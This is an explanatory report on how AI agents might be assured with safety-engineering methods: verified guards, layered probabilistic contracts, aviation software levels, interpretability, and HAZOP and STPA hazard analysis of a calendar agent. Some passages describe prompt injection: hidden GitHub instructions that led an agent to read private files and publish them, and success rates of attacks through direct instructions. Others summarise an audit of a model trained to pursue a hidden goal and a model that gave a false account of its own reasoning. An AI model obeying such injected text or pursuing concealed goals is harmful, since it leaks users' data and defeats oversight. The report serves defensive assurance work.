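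The share of rules that code could enforce varied with the work, from 17 of 18 for an in-car assistant and 42 of 51 for customer service to only 34 of 57 for an assistant that handles medical records. The medical figure is less certain because the original benchmark had no rules, so language models wrote them. All three figures count rules without weighting them by severity, so the worst hazard could fall under a rule that code can't enforce.

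Each of those rules concerned tone, prohibited invented information, prescribed the order of a conversation, or needed common sense. Developers can occasionally replace such a rule with a cruder one that code can enforce. For example, "Do not offer compensation unless the customer asks" requires someone to interpret what the customer wrote. Code could instead block the compensation tool until the customer types the word "compensation", but this would turn away people who ask in other words.

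Better models also break fewer rules. When Hong and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, the share of customer-service runs with a violation fell from 52% to 20%. A working guard can reduce violations of an enforceable rule to zero, and in their experiments agents with guards completed at least as many tasks as agents without them.

### A guard with a proof

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a guard for agents that is close to a possibly perfect channel. They wrote its rules for simulated retail, airline and telecom agents in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. The policies contain 45 rules for 43 tools in 583 lines, a small fraction of the size of Sizewell B's primary software, although they run on much other code. The team proved that the guard allows an action only if the action satisfies the formal meaning of the rules. If data is missing or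 malformed, the guard blocks the action.

Tests of the guard used five language models of up to 27 billion parameters. The agents carried out at least 33 actions that the rules forbid without the guard, and none with it. Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the agent learned only that the guard had blocked an action, and to 70.9% when it also learned why, which let it, for example, ask the customer to confirm.

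The guard did less well on a second measure, in which a language model read each conversation and judged whether the agent had broken the benchmark's full written policy, including the parts not turned into code. The judge flagged 9.7% of conversations without the guard and 5.6% with it. These figures are approximate because the judge was one of the models under test and made mistakes. Even so, a guard with no known violations of its own rules may leave a large share of the policy breaches in place.

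### Three layers with probabilistic guarantees

A guard that works at a single point may not have all the information it needs. In their May 2026 position paper, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues argue that no single layer of checks can establish that an agent is safe, because the relevant facts become available at different times. Their example is a care-home robot that a caregiver sends to three rooms to check on the residents and bring water if needed.

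| Layer | When it acts | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Before the robot observes anything | Whether the plan fits the request, the policy and ethical rules | Rejects a visit during rest hours |
| Operational | Once sensors have reported on the surroundings | Whether this is a situation the robot is certified for | Blocks a room where a clinical procedure is under way |
| Functional | While the robot moves | Speed, force and distance | Stops when a resident enters the corridor |

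Each layer has a contract, which specifies what the layer assumes and what it then guarantees, with some probability. The guarantee of the user layer is the assumption of the operational layer, whose guarantee is in turn the assumption of the functional layer. The robot is safe only if all three guarantees hold. If their probabilities are pU, pO and pF, then

P(safe) ≥ pU + pO + pF − 2

This holds whether or not the layers fail independently. With illustrative success probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, the bound is 0.77. Testers who know how often each layer succeeds on plans that have passed the earlier layers can multiply those probabilities instead. Bensalem and colleagues assume 0.94 for the operational layer and 0.96 for the functional one, which gives 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or about 0.86. The paper also gives a formula that adds the probabilities that two layers fail together. This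 formula produces an upper bound, although the paper presents it as a tighter lower bound. In the paper's example it comes to 0.830, while the exact value is 0.826.

The first formula implies that the chance of failure is at most the sum of the three layers' chances of failure. In Littlewood and Rushby's system, the chances multiply because either channel can prevent the same accident. Here each layer deals with a different danger, so none can make up for another's failure. Three layers that each fail once in 1,000 times may together fail up to three times in 1,000. The user layer is likely to be the weakest, since it must decide whether a plan reflects what the person wanted. Bensalem and colleagues expect it to combine formal rules with a neural network, so part of the safety claim would again rest on AI.

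They call their bounds a target for certification and list what is missing. Standard statistics assume independent trials, but each step an agent takes depends on the steps before it. The uncertainty in each layer's estimate adds to the uncertainty of the total. If several layers use the same language model, one fault in it may defeat them all, and changing the model means estimating every probability again. They would also like guarantees to weaken gradually as conditions drift from those in testing, but this requires a measure of how much two plans differ in meaning, and nobody has a suitable one for language. The design also covers only one agent, and messages from other agents would need their own checks.

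The functional layer does little for an agent that only handles records, though the distinction between the other two layers is still useful. A hospital can establish in advance that an agent is allowed to change doses for a certain ward, but only the current chart shows whether the patient is still taking the drug.

### How guards fail

A guard can do exactly what its developers specified and still cause harm. In 1997 the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main displays went blank. Littlewood and Rushby recount that a monitor had been set to treat roll rates above 40 degrees a second as faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset. Proving that the monitor's code met its specification would not have helped, because the limit itself was wrong. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*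 (2026) makes the general point that such checking is sound only relative to a formal description and does not establish that the description fits the world.

The rate of false alarms must be estimated separately, because adding a monitor introduces them. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the required confidence in a low rate should depend on what an alarm triggers, ranging from modest for a warning to the pilots to very high for an automatic reset in flight. For agents, this favours guards that send a blocked action to a person over guards that cancel it silently.

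A guard may also rely on the same bad data as the agent. If a patient's chart omits a drug allergy, the agent will propose the drug and the guard will approve it. Sankar and colleagues draw the guard's facts from the database rather than from the model's assertions, which removes one source of error. Their guarantee still holds only if those facts are correct and every consequential action passes through the guard. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* requires an analysis of whether a guard and the AI component depend on similar data streams. In the two-channel formula, a shared data fault belongs in C, which already dominates the result.

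Conventional software is also a poor guard when only AI can perceive the danger. A guard for a self-driving car, for example, has to detect pedestrians, which conventional code does badly. Bloomfield and Rushby allow a guard to use AI if it differs enough from the AI it checks, but the safety case templates keep AI out of the guards because it could make them impossible to verify. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) call the limited performance of verifiable monitors a major bottleneck and derive conditions under which a monitor may use the AI's outputs without losing its guarantee. If the guard is itself a language model, nobody can plausibly call it perfect, so assessors must return to the formula with the unknown covariance.

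The rules may also be too narrow. In 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped for lack of fuel although other tanks held plenty. The computer in charge was giving correct commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor should check properties of the whole system, such as the amount of fuel in each tank, since individual programs usually meet their own requirements. An agent's guard should likewise check the total paid to a customer as well as each payment. Otherwise, an agent that mistakenly repeats a $200 refund 20 times will stay within its per-payment limit.

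### A narrower agent as the price

Many harms have no rule that code could check. Bloomfield and Rushby concede this for general-purpose agents, which write software, do research or answer letters. For such work, it isn't easy to specify a correct result or check for one.

Their answer is to give the system a specific purpose, so that engineers can identify its hazards, work out how dependable it has to be and design the checks around it. The survey by Hong and colleagues fits this advice. Of 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security, five had checkable rules for the agent as a whole, and all five were for agents with a fixed job and a short list of tools. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had such rules. On this view, developers who can't write down what an agent must never do have no basis for a high safety claim, and should remove tools until they can.

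That can keep agents from completing legitimate tasks. In another of Sankar and colleagues' tests, the guard let agents read a customer's own records and public data but change nothing. Attempts to make the agents misbehave through direct instructions succeeded 5.9% of the time, down from 57.9%, but the agents completed only 12.5% of legitimate tasks, down from 53.1%. In telecom, where the legitimate tasks required no changes, agents completed as many as before. Most of the loss thus came from withholding permissions that the work required, and a real deployment would include some of those permissions, with rules for their use.

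Restricting what an agent can do works best when the harm comes from an action. A company can cap an agent's refunds at $50 each and $1,000 a day, accept that some refunds will go to people who don't deserve them, and estimate that error rate with a few hundred tests. An agent that gives medical advice causes harm through what it writes, and restricting its tools does not improve the advice. Its developer has to test the advice or have a clinician review it before the patient sees it.

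## The case that process levels prove little about learned behavior

Where a guard cannot make an agent safe, as with medical advice, few developers can run enough tests to show that dangerous failures are extremely rare. They could instead present a demanding development process as evidence, but sceptics doubt that this would prove much. Some argue that nobody has shown that rigorous processes achieve the failure rates associated with the levels, even for ordinary software. Others accept that the processes work there, but point out that they apply to what developers write, whereas an agent's behaviour comes mostly from training.

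### Test coverage and defects

Coverage is easier to study than most parts of the levels, because tools measure it automatically and many projects record their bugs, but the results are mixed. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) reports that Kochhar and colleagues found no significant correlation between test coverage and the number of bugs after release in 100 open-source Java projects. They found a moderate correlation when they divided coverage by code complexity, but that may only mean that complex projects have more bugs. According to *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (2021), Inozemtseva and Holmes compared test suites with the same number of tests and found only a low to moderate correlation between coverage and how well the tests detected faults. In *On the Relation Between Unit Testing and Code Quality* (2019), statement coverage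 explained 2.9% of the variation in defects between files, and several files with 100% coverage had more than one defect.

These findings apply only loosely to flight software. Programmers may test the riskiest files most thoroughly, which would hide any benefit of testing. A test can also run a line of code without checking that the result is right. DO-178C reduces that risk because it takes the expected results from the requirements and uses coverage only to find gaps in the tests.

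Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, came closer to aviation practice. They studied about 6,000 lines of code that controlled where a small scientific satellite, HETE-2, pointed. They first tested the software against its specification alone, then added tests until they reached MC/DC, the Level A criterion. The additional tests found important errors that the specification-based tests could not detect and that a weaker coverage criterion would have missed. Much of the unexplored code handled sensor faults and other abnormal conditions. In one place, developers had changed how the software worked but had not updated the code that accounted for whether the satellite's solar paddles were open. MC/DC testing took about 40% of the total testing time. The study is good evidence that testing to MC/DC can find real faults, but it covers one program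 and did not measure how often that program failed in space.

A comparison of finished code was less favourable. *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (German, 2003) reports no significant difference in anomaly rates between Level A and Level B software in large assessments of military avionics, where analysts examined the code without running it. German gives no figures for the comparison, and many anomalies may never cause a failure. The two levels also share most of their objectives, so Level A software may still be better than Level D. The programming language made a clearer difference. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) quotes German's finding that anomaly rates were consistently high in C, while code in SPARK, a restricted language designed for analysis, had about one anomaly per 250 lines.

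### Jackson's criticism of DO-178B

Jackson (2009), in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, calls MC/DC extremely costly and its benefits unsubstantiated. Dupuy and Leveson had published their results nine years earlier, but a single case was unlikely to settle the question. Jackson also objects more broadly that certification standards make developers use the same, often outdated, techniques everywhere and produce large amounts of documentation of doubtful value. He argues that developers should instead state the few properties that matter most and give direct evidence for each. For a radiotherapy machine, one such property is that the patient does not receive an excessive dose.

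This argument comes from *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report by a committee of the US National Research Council. The committee accepted that a better process can lead to better software, but found the correlation too weak to serve as evidence that a particular system is dependable. A factory can test a sample of its products and draw conclusions about the rest because the same process makes large numbers of identical items. Software engineers rarely build the same thing twice, so evidence about one system rarely applies to another.

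Jackson nevertheless concedes that burdensome processes seem to go with more dependable software. This may be because companies with the strictest processes tend to attract and reward meticulous, risk-averse people. If that is right, a company that copies the process without the culture will get much less from it. An AI company that ships a new model every few weeks could fill in every Level A form and still lack the habits that made the forms useful in aviation.

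Process is also needed to establish that direct evidence concerns the product in use. In 2003, officials certified an electronic voting system for an election, but the voting booths contained a different version. A developer can make the same mistake by testing an agent on one version of a model and deploying it on another. Jackson therefore considers a rigorous process necessary, though it need not be burdensome.

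### Attempts to test the standards

McDermid (2014), in *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, thought it infeasible to show whether software safety standards work by correlating them with accidents, because critical failures are too rare and safety also depends on the engineers' skill, their managers and their tools. McDermid proposed testing instead whether each higher level removes more doubt about the software than the level below. Experts could first judge this on paper, and researchers could then run experiments with students and finally analyse company data. McDermid suspected that some standards, such as the European standard for railway software, would fail even the paper test.

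Daniels found no public evidence of the defect rate at Level A, or of any difference between the levels, and proposed a more direct experiment. One team would verify an existing open-source program to Level D. A second team would verify it to Level C and then do the additional work for Levels B and A. Researchers could then compare the defects found at each level with the effort spent. Another contribution, *On the efficacy of safety-related software standards* (2014), offered little hope that anyone could determine before delivery whether a product is safe to use, though better standards might make it cheaper to learn this in service.

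The workshop also produced a theory of why the levels might work. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, argue that additional reviews and proofs should make people more confident that a program contains no dangerous faults at all. Let p be the probability that it has none, and let q be the probability that it fails on any one flight if it does have some. The probability that it completes n flights without failing is

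p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n

The second term shrinks as flights accumulate, but the first does not. The difference is large over the life of an aircraft type, as these figures for q = 1 in a million show:

| Flights | Chance of no failure if p = 0 | Chance of no failure if p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90.5% | 99.9% |
| 1 million | 36.8% | 99.4% |
| 10 million | under 0.01% | 99.0% |

Regulators also want protection in case the program does have a fault. Flight tests provide some, but far too little to cover the aircraft type's whole service life. Rushby and colleagues point out that regulators initially need confidence only in the first few months, when few aircraft are flying, and that each period without a failure supports confidence in the next, longer one. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) give an example in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. If assessors are 95%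 confident that a program has no faults, failure-free testing makes it likely that the program will then run ten times as long without failing. About 10,000 hours of failure-free testing can therefore support a first year in which the fleet flies 100,000 hours.

The theory fits how regulators behave, but it depends on p, which nobody had established for any DO-178C level when Rushby and colleagues wrote. They suggested starting with certifiers' opinions, for instance by asking how many of 100 systems that had met a given group of objectives would ever fail because of flawed low-level requirements. The theory also offers little help with a language model. No one can credibly claim that a model probably has no dangerous faults, and if p is close to zero, the developer has only the second term, which has to come from testing.

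### What the aviation record supports

Defenders of the standards can reply that the software has worked, whatever the theory. The clean record that Daniels and Tudor found for DO-178B software in passenger service covers nearly 30 years, and by the end more than 27,000 commercial jets were flying. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, also attribute the accidents of modern aircraft to mistakes in requirements, not to failures of verification. They describe the verification methods as elementary, mainly code reviews, static analysis and testing. If these methods removed few faults, coding errors should have caused at least a few crashes.

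This accident record is the best evidence that rigor does some good, but it has no comparison group. Regulators do not let airlines use Level D software where a failure would be catastrophic, so nobody knows how much worse it would perform there. The record also leaves out software failures that did not end in an accident. Daniels describes a Boeing 777 that pitched up suddenly near Perth, Australia, after a failure in the unit that supplied its air and motion data. The pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally. An AI agent that processes records overnight has nobody watching who could step in like this.

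Rigorous software development also arrived alongside other safety measures. Manufacturers put great effort into requirements and preferred proven designs. Rushby, quoted by Daniels, partly credits safety culture, experience and conservatism, and worries that outsourcing is eroding them. Regulators order corrections, require airlines and manufacturers to report incidents, and can ground a fleet, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX in 2019. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults greatly improves long-term safety, even if aircraft keep flying after a fault is discovered and some repairs are imperfect.

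Aviation's record therefore supports confidence in its safety system as a whole, but not in a particular failure rate for Level A or a particular benefit from any of the 71 objectives. Daniels worries that a company trying to cut costs could unknowingly drop the practice that prevents accidents. Developers of AI agents might copy the objectives but leave out the incident reports, the conservative design or the regulator's power to ground a fleet, without knowing which of these mattered most.

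### Khlaaf on design and learning

The objection about training does not depend on doubts about the failure rates. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), written for the security company Trail of Bits, the safety engineer Khlaaf calls the effectiveness of safety methods for conventional software well established but thinks they fall short for AI. The paper dates from March 2023 and uses GPT-3 and the first version of Claude as examples, so it is not a response to current agents, although it appeared on a preprint server in June 2026.

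Safety engineers call the use of more rigorous techniques at higher SILs "production excellence." This practice relies on the assumption that people can determine what a system will do by how they design and build it. Khlaaf argues that the design of a machine-learning model determines only how the model learns, not what it learns. Even if a reviewer checks every line of the training program and finds it correct, the resulting model may still recommend a dangerous dose. Many techniques that give confidence in ordinary code, such as static analysis and formal verification, also have no established equivalent for a trained model.

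Khlaaf still sees value in process. Conventional code surrounds every model, and errors in that code can change what the model does. In one case, an undefined number in the software caused a vehicle to accelerate out of control. For the model itself, Khlaaf wants production excellence to cover the data, with developers recording where it came from and how they processed it. Khlaaf also wants developers to define the conditions a system is meant to operate in, because nobody can assess the risks of a general-purpose model in every possible use. Khlaaf warns that safety terms can mislead when a developer has not achieved the rigor they imply. A level on an agent's label could also mislead a buyer who took it to describe the model.

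The argument has become somewhat weaker since 2023, because developers of language models now write down some of what they want a model to learn, in long documents about how it should behave, and train the model on them. But they still have to find out whether the model learned what the documents describe. The argument is even stronger for a company that builds an agent on another company's model. Its engineers may have full records for the prompt, the tools and the tests, but none for the data that shaped most of the agent's responses.

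### Understanding how a system works

In a 2024 report, Bloomfield and Rushby make a related argument about what turns tests into evidence. They ask for near-complete understanding of how a critical system works, which hazards it creates and how its design removes or reduces them. Tests alone cannot supply this understanding. An engineer who tests a steel beam at a few loads can infer how it will behave at the loads in between, because the strength of steel varies smoothly. Software can behave differently on two nearly identical inputs. But a programmer who has read the code may know that it treats every payment below $200 the same way, and can therefore infer from a few tests in that range how it handles the rest.

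Developers of a language model usually lack that knowledge, because they develop its behaviour by experiment. If an agent correctly refuses to raise a dose in 500 conversations, nobody can point to the rule it applied or show that it will apply the same rule in the next conversation. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore consider it infeasible at present to rely on AI components being free of faults, so they prefer guards.

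According to a 2025 paper, the usual process breaks down for machine learning because it is difficult to specify how the system works and to verify that it meets the specification. General-purpose models add a difficulty at an earlier step, since their developers do not know where customers will use them and so cannot identify the hazards of each use. That task falls to whoever builds the application. A hospital, for example, can analyse what a wrong dose would do, but it depends on the supplier for any explanation of how the model chooses a dose.

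The demand for understanding may be too strict for modest risks. Doctors prescribe some drugs without fully knowing how they work, because trials have shown their effects, and a company may reasonably use an agent with a measured error rate of 1 in 1,000 to sort its mail. But a trial of ordinary size cannot establish a failure rate of one in a million, so the lack of understanding matters when the required rate is that low. Process levels are supposed to provide the most assurance at the lowest failure rates, but that is also where learned components fit them worst.

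### A SIL for a statistical model

Braband of Siemens Mobility, a railway supplier, and Schäbe of TÜV Rheinland, a certification company, separate the assignment of a level from the evidence for it. Their paper *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) concludes that AI needs a SIL if it performs a safety-related task. Engineers treat the control system as a black box when they determine its SIL, so the SIL is the same whether the box contains relays, ordinary code or a neural network.

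Whether a system contains ordinary software or a machine-learning model matters when the developer has to show that it meets its SIL. For ordinary software, IEC 61508 accepts a rigorous process as enough, and engineers assign none of the permitted failure probability to the software. Braband and Schäbe regard a machine-learning model as a statistical model, which will sometimes give a wrong answer even if its developers made no mistake. They therefore count its errors as random failures, which must fit within the same permitted failure probability as the hardware's.

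Their example is a system that sorts objects into two groups by a single measurement. Braband and Schäbe split the SIL 1 limit of 10% equally between the hardware and the algorithm. The algorithm's 5% covers two kinds of error:

α + 2γ = 0.025 + 2 × 0.0125 = 0.05

Here α is the probability of a dangerous misclassification, and γ allows for the chance that the values estimated from the training data are wrong. With the same proportions at SIL 4, the permitted probability of misclassification would be 1 in 40,000.

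Even this small example requires the assessor to know that the measurements follow a normal distribution. Fitting a straight line to data that follow a curve gives wrong answers however much data the developer collects, and the usual summary statistics may not reveal the mistake. An assessor must therefore check whether the model suits the problem, whether the training data represent real use, and how the system handles unusual inputs. This gets harder as models become more flexible, and a language model is an extreme case. Braband and Schäbe see two ways to avoid this work. The developer can use AI only where a failure has no critical consequences, or can add a guard that has the necessary SIL.

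The broadest form of scepticism goes too far, because a level can set how much evidence a hospital needs for an agent even if the usual list of techniques cannot provide it. However, Braband and Schäbe's accounting works only if the model's errors have a stable probability in use.

### Whether disciplined training gives predictable behaviour

Training is a process that developers can carry out with more or less care. If careful training reliably produced the intended behaviour, a standard could prescribe it much as DO-178C prescribes reviews. Recent work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives some support to this idea and some reason to doubt it.

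In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training older Claude models to behave well. In one experiment, they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. Its rate of misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test that put the model itself in fictional dilemmas, a very different task from advising a person. Training models on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why, also helped. These results weaken the claim that developers cannot influence what a model learns beyond the examples they give it.

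In the same work, researchers trained a model directly on cases like those in the test. Its score on that test improved, but its behaviour in separate audits did not. If agents are graded by their tests, a developer who trains an agent until it passes the required suite may therefore change little else. A reviewer can see when a programmer has written code to satisfy a particular test, but a developer needs a different test to find out whether a trained model has the same problem.

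Only some training therefore carries over to new situations, and researchers learn which by testing it. This is a serious limitation for a safety standard, which can require a technique in advance only if people have good reason to expect it to work on the next product, in this case a new model with different training. Kutasov and colleagues have identified promising techniques, but near-perfect behaviour on one set of fictional dilemmas is no basis for predicting how often a hospital agent will recommend a dangerous dose.

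### Interpretability as a substitute for design knowledge

Interpretability research tries to explain how a model's internal activity produces its outputs. If it succeeded, it could supply some of the understanding that Bloomfield and Rushby require. One example is the rule that a higher dose needs a doctor's order and a pharmacist's confirmation. Researchers might find the internal features that represent the order and the confirmation, and show that the model proposes a higher dose only when both are active. A few hundred tests would then be much stronger evidence, because researchers would have a reason to expect the same mechanism to operate in other conversations. Researchers could also look for mechanisms that no requirement calls for, as reviewers of ordinary code do.

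In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had partial success tracing the steps by which one Claude model reached particular answers. When asked how it had added two numbers, the model described the method taught in schools, but the trace showed a different one, so a model's own explanation cannot replace tracing. They got satisfying insight from tracing for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a successful trace explains only one answer, which is not enough for a safety claim that has to cover every answer the agent might give.

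*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes another experiment, in which four teams tried to find out what was wrong with a model deliberately trained to pursue an unwanted goal. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth had no access to the model's internals or its training data. The successful teams also searched the training data, so interpretability alone does not explain their success. An assessor would also need to know that a model has no other unwanted goals, which is harder to show than finding one that was planted.

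These methods can help to find faults, and a demanding level could reasonably require a model's supplier to use them. Under DO-178C, a completed review is taken as evidence that few faults remain, but these methods do not yet justify that inference. A hospital that uses a model through its supplier's interface could not repeat the analysis and would have to rely on the supplier's report.

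## Whether a level can be assigned to an agent with open-ended functions

A hospital has to decide which level to require of an agent, even if nobody can yet show that a model qualifies for a high one. Braband and Schäbe's black-box approach to assigning a SIL works when the system's task can be stated. A SIL belongs to a defined function, and a DAL follows from a list of the ways an aircraft function can fail, such as the three in the FAA's windshear example. No such list exists for an agent that can read a mailbox and send messages, because every request gives it a different job, such as arranging a lunch or negotiating a redundancy payment.

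*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written by the safety consultancy Adelard for the UK's nuclear regulator, links the problem to autonomy. When an AI system controls a single actuator, engineers can list its failures with some confidence, for instance as values that are too high or too low. Agents belong to the highest of Adelard's four autonomy levels because they plan sequences of actions across several systems. Adelard thinks it unlikely that anyone could identify every possible action at that level, let alone work out which ones are safe. Designers of automated cars have a similar difficulty. *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, by Warg, Skoglund and colleagues, treats a complete set of top-level safety requirements as the key to ensuring that such cars drive safely.

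### Functional hazard assessment of a calendar agent

A small agent can show where the established methods of hazard analysis help. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. Its three tools list events, change an event and send an email. In the paper's example, the user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at noon, when they already have a meeting with a colleague. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 p.m. and the user agrees. The agent's email about the change then reveals the medical appointment, even though there is no attacker and all three tools work.

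Aviation engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment, in which they list a system's functions and ask what happens if each one is lost, wrong or mistimed.

| Function | Lost | Wrong | Mistimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the calendar | The agent misses a clash | It misreads a date | It works from an old copy |
| Move a meeting | Two meetings overlap | It moves a job interview instead of a routine call | It moves the meeting after people have set off |
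| Notify the attendees | Someone waits in an empty room | The email gives the wrong time | The email arrives after the meeting |

Most of these failures are nuisances, and how bad the worst ones are depends on whose calendar it is.

The leaked appointment has no obvious place in the table, since the agent gave the right person the right time. A careful analyst might put it under "wrong", but nothing in the method would prompt them to consider it. A bigger problem is that the table has rows only for listed functions. The developer provides an email tool to "notify the attendees", but the tool will send any text to any address. If the agent used it to accept a contract, no listed function would have failed, so the assessment would have no row for the event. With a general-purpose agent, most of the possible rows would be missing.

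### HAZOP and its guide words

The chemical industry's usual method is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which dates from the 1970s. A team takes each part of a process and combines what should happen there with a fixed set of guide words, to stimulate ideas about how reality might deviate from the intention. "More" applied to temperature, for example, means that something gets too hot. Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, reproduces the standard guide words, most of which also work for the step "email each attendee the new time":

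| Guide word | Meaning | Calendar agent |
|---|---|---|
| No | Nothing happens | Sends no email |
| More | Too much | Sends 400 emails instead of four |
| As well as | The intended result, with additions | Gives the new time and mentions the medical appointment |
| Part of | Only some of the intended result | Tells three of the five attendees |
| Reverse | The opposite | Confirms the old time |
| Other than | Something else entirely | Tells a client that the project is cancelled |
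| Before | Too early in the sequence | Sends the email before the calendar has accepted the change |

This time the method leads straight to the leak, under "as well as". "More" suggests a limit on the number of emails.

*A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) adds guide words for AI, including "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". The slides, which Britain's Health and Safety Executive funded, apply them to a self-driving factory vehicle that might mistake a shiny floor for open space. For the calendar agent, "overconfidence" could mean picking one of two colleagues called Bob without asking, and "drift" could mean making worse choices as the user's working habits change.

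A HAZOP team cannot fully analyse the guide word "other than", meaning that something else entirely happens, for an agent's email tool. In a chemical pipe, the wrong liquid is probably one of the substances on the site, and the team can go through them. For the email tool, "other than" covers every message a language model can write, so the team can record examples but never a complete list.

A HAZOP study also grows quickly. Guiochet studied a robot with 15 tasks. One of them, helping a patient to stand up, had nine conditions and six applicable guide words, which made 54 deviations to consider. Guiochet warns that too many deviations can overwhelm a study, that a badly defined boundary makes its results questionable, and that analysts may interpret the same guide word differently. An agent that can take on any office task has no clear boundary.

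HAZOP can also miss harm that occurs when a system works as intended. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) explains that the method assumes problems arise only when a system departs from its design intent. Suppose a doctor's assistant tells the agent to clear Friday afternoon, and it cancels six patients' appointments. The agent did what the user asked, but the patients may still come to harm. Khlaaf therefore insists that a safety analysis must cover harm from intended behaviour as well as from failures.

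### STPA and unsafe control actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the losses people want to avoid and works back to the actions that could cause them. Doshi and colleagues adapt it to the calendar agent. They list the people affected, including those who never use the agent, and ask what each group values. For example, a leak of private information is a loss to the user, who values privacy, and a late notice is a loss to the other attendees, who value prompt news. They then look for behaviour that could lead to each loss and decide which losses are important enough to prevent.

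Analysts can search for that behaviour with the checklist in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which covers whether each control action could be unsafe because it is absent, incorrect, mistimed, in the wrong sequence, prolonged or stopped early. Checking for prolonged actions reveals a hazard missing from the tables above, in which the agent keeps negotiating a new time by email for days while the attendees assume that the old time still holds. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adds accidents that happen because a system's capabilities have changed, for instance after retraining, while its safeguards have not. Ordinary STPA typically omits these because it usually deals with systems whose capabilities are fixed.

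The analysis of the calendar agent produced two rules precise enough for software to enforce. The agent must not reveal an event's details to anyone who is not attending it, and it must email every attendee immediately after each change. Doshi and colleagues then wrote a formal model of the agent's tools and had a program check every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Without the rules, the program quickly found sequences that leaked private data, and with them it found none. This result applies only to the formal model, because the team had not yet built the software to enforce the rules on a real agent.

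Applying these rules still requires judgement. Anything the agent derives from private information is also private, and the agent chose 3 p.m. because of the medical appointment. On a strict reading, it could not tell the colleague the new time without the user's approval.

STPA works best for an agent whose functions can't be listed, because it doesn't start from a list of functions. It does need a list of losses, which is short for a calendar agent, but an agent that can do any office work could cause almost any loss an office can suffer. Doshi and colleagues restrict their method to agents with a specific task because precise safety requirements are hard to write for more general agents.

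STPA does not produce a level either. It identifies how a loss could happen, but Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* that it does not estimate how much risk remains. Their own method does produce a score, which is 2,563,283 for a warehouse robot. They warn that these scores are useful only for comparison because nobody has calibrated them against real losses.

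### Grading what the agent can do

A developer who cannot list an agent's functions can still grade its permissions by the worst use of each, the money or data at stake, and whether anyone could undo the result. Banks classify their models on partly similar grounds. For the calendar agent, a developer might write:

| Permission | Worst plausible result | Can the user undo it? | A limit that could lower the grade |
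|---|---|---|---|
| Read events | None alone, but it supplies private details for later actions | Not applicable | Hide events that are not involved in the clash |
| Change events | A missed operation or court date | Yes, if someone notices in time | Ask before changing events that the user has marked |
| Email colleagues | Private details spread through the company | No | Use approved templates |
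| Email anyone | Disclosure of trade secrets, or a false commitment to a client | No | Ask the user to confirm |

The grade then applies to a permission instead of a function, so it changes when the developer knowingly adds a tool or loosens a limit, not when the user asks for something new.

Two tools can be more dangerous together than separately. Doshi and colleagues describe a case on GitHub in which hidden instructions made an agent read private files and then publish their contents. Reading the files and publishing text were both ordinary permissions. A developer therefore has to grade combinations of tools as well as individual tools, and 20 tools make 190 pairs. To reduce this work, Doshi and colleagues would label each tool with what it can do, how confidential its data is and whether its output is trustworthy. A general rule could then block private data from any tool that writes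 to the outside world. The labels must be correct, which is harder to ensure if an agent can pick up new tools from strangers while it works.

Grading by permission also depends on each tool having a worst case that can be bounded. A refund tool with a $200 limit has one, but an email tool does not, because the person who reads the message may act on it. An email from a finance director's account can lead someone to transfer a million dollars, even if the agent has no access to the bank. A tool that runs any code the model writes is just as hard to bound. A general-purpose agent usually has both tools, so grading it by its permissions will often give the highest level available. That grade is correct but not very useful, because nearly all general-purpose agents would get it. Khlaaf compares the problem with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design for particular conditions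 and have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle.

### Severity and control in MIL-STD-882E

Grading by permissions leaves out how closely anyone supervises the agent. The US military's *MIL-STD-882E* takes account of supervision by combining severity with the software's degree of control in a software criticality index from 1 to 5, with 1 the most demanding:

| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
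|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: acts with no possibility of planned, safe intervention | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: acts, but leaves time for independent safeguards to intervene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant: someone or something else must complete each command, and there are redundant, independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential: informs decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
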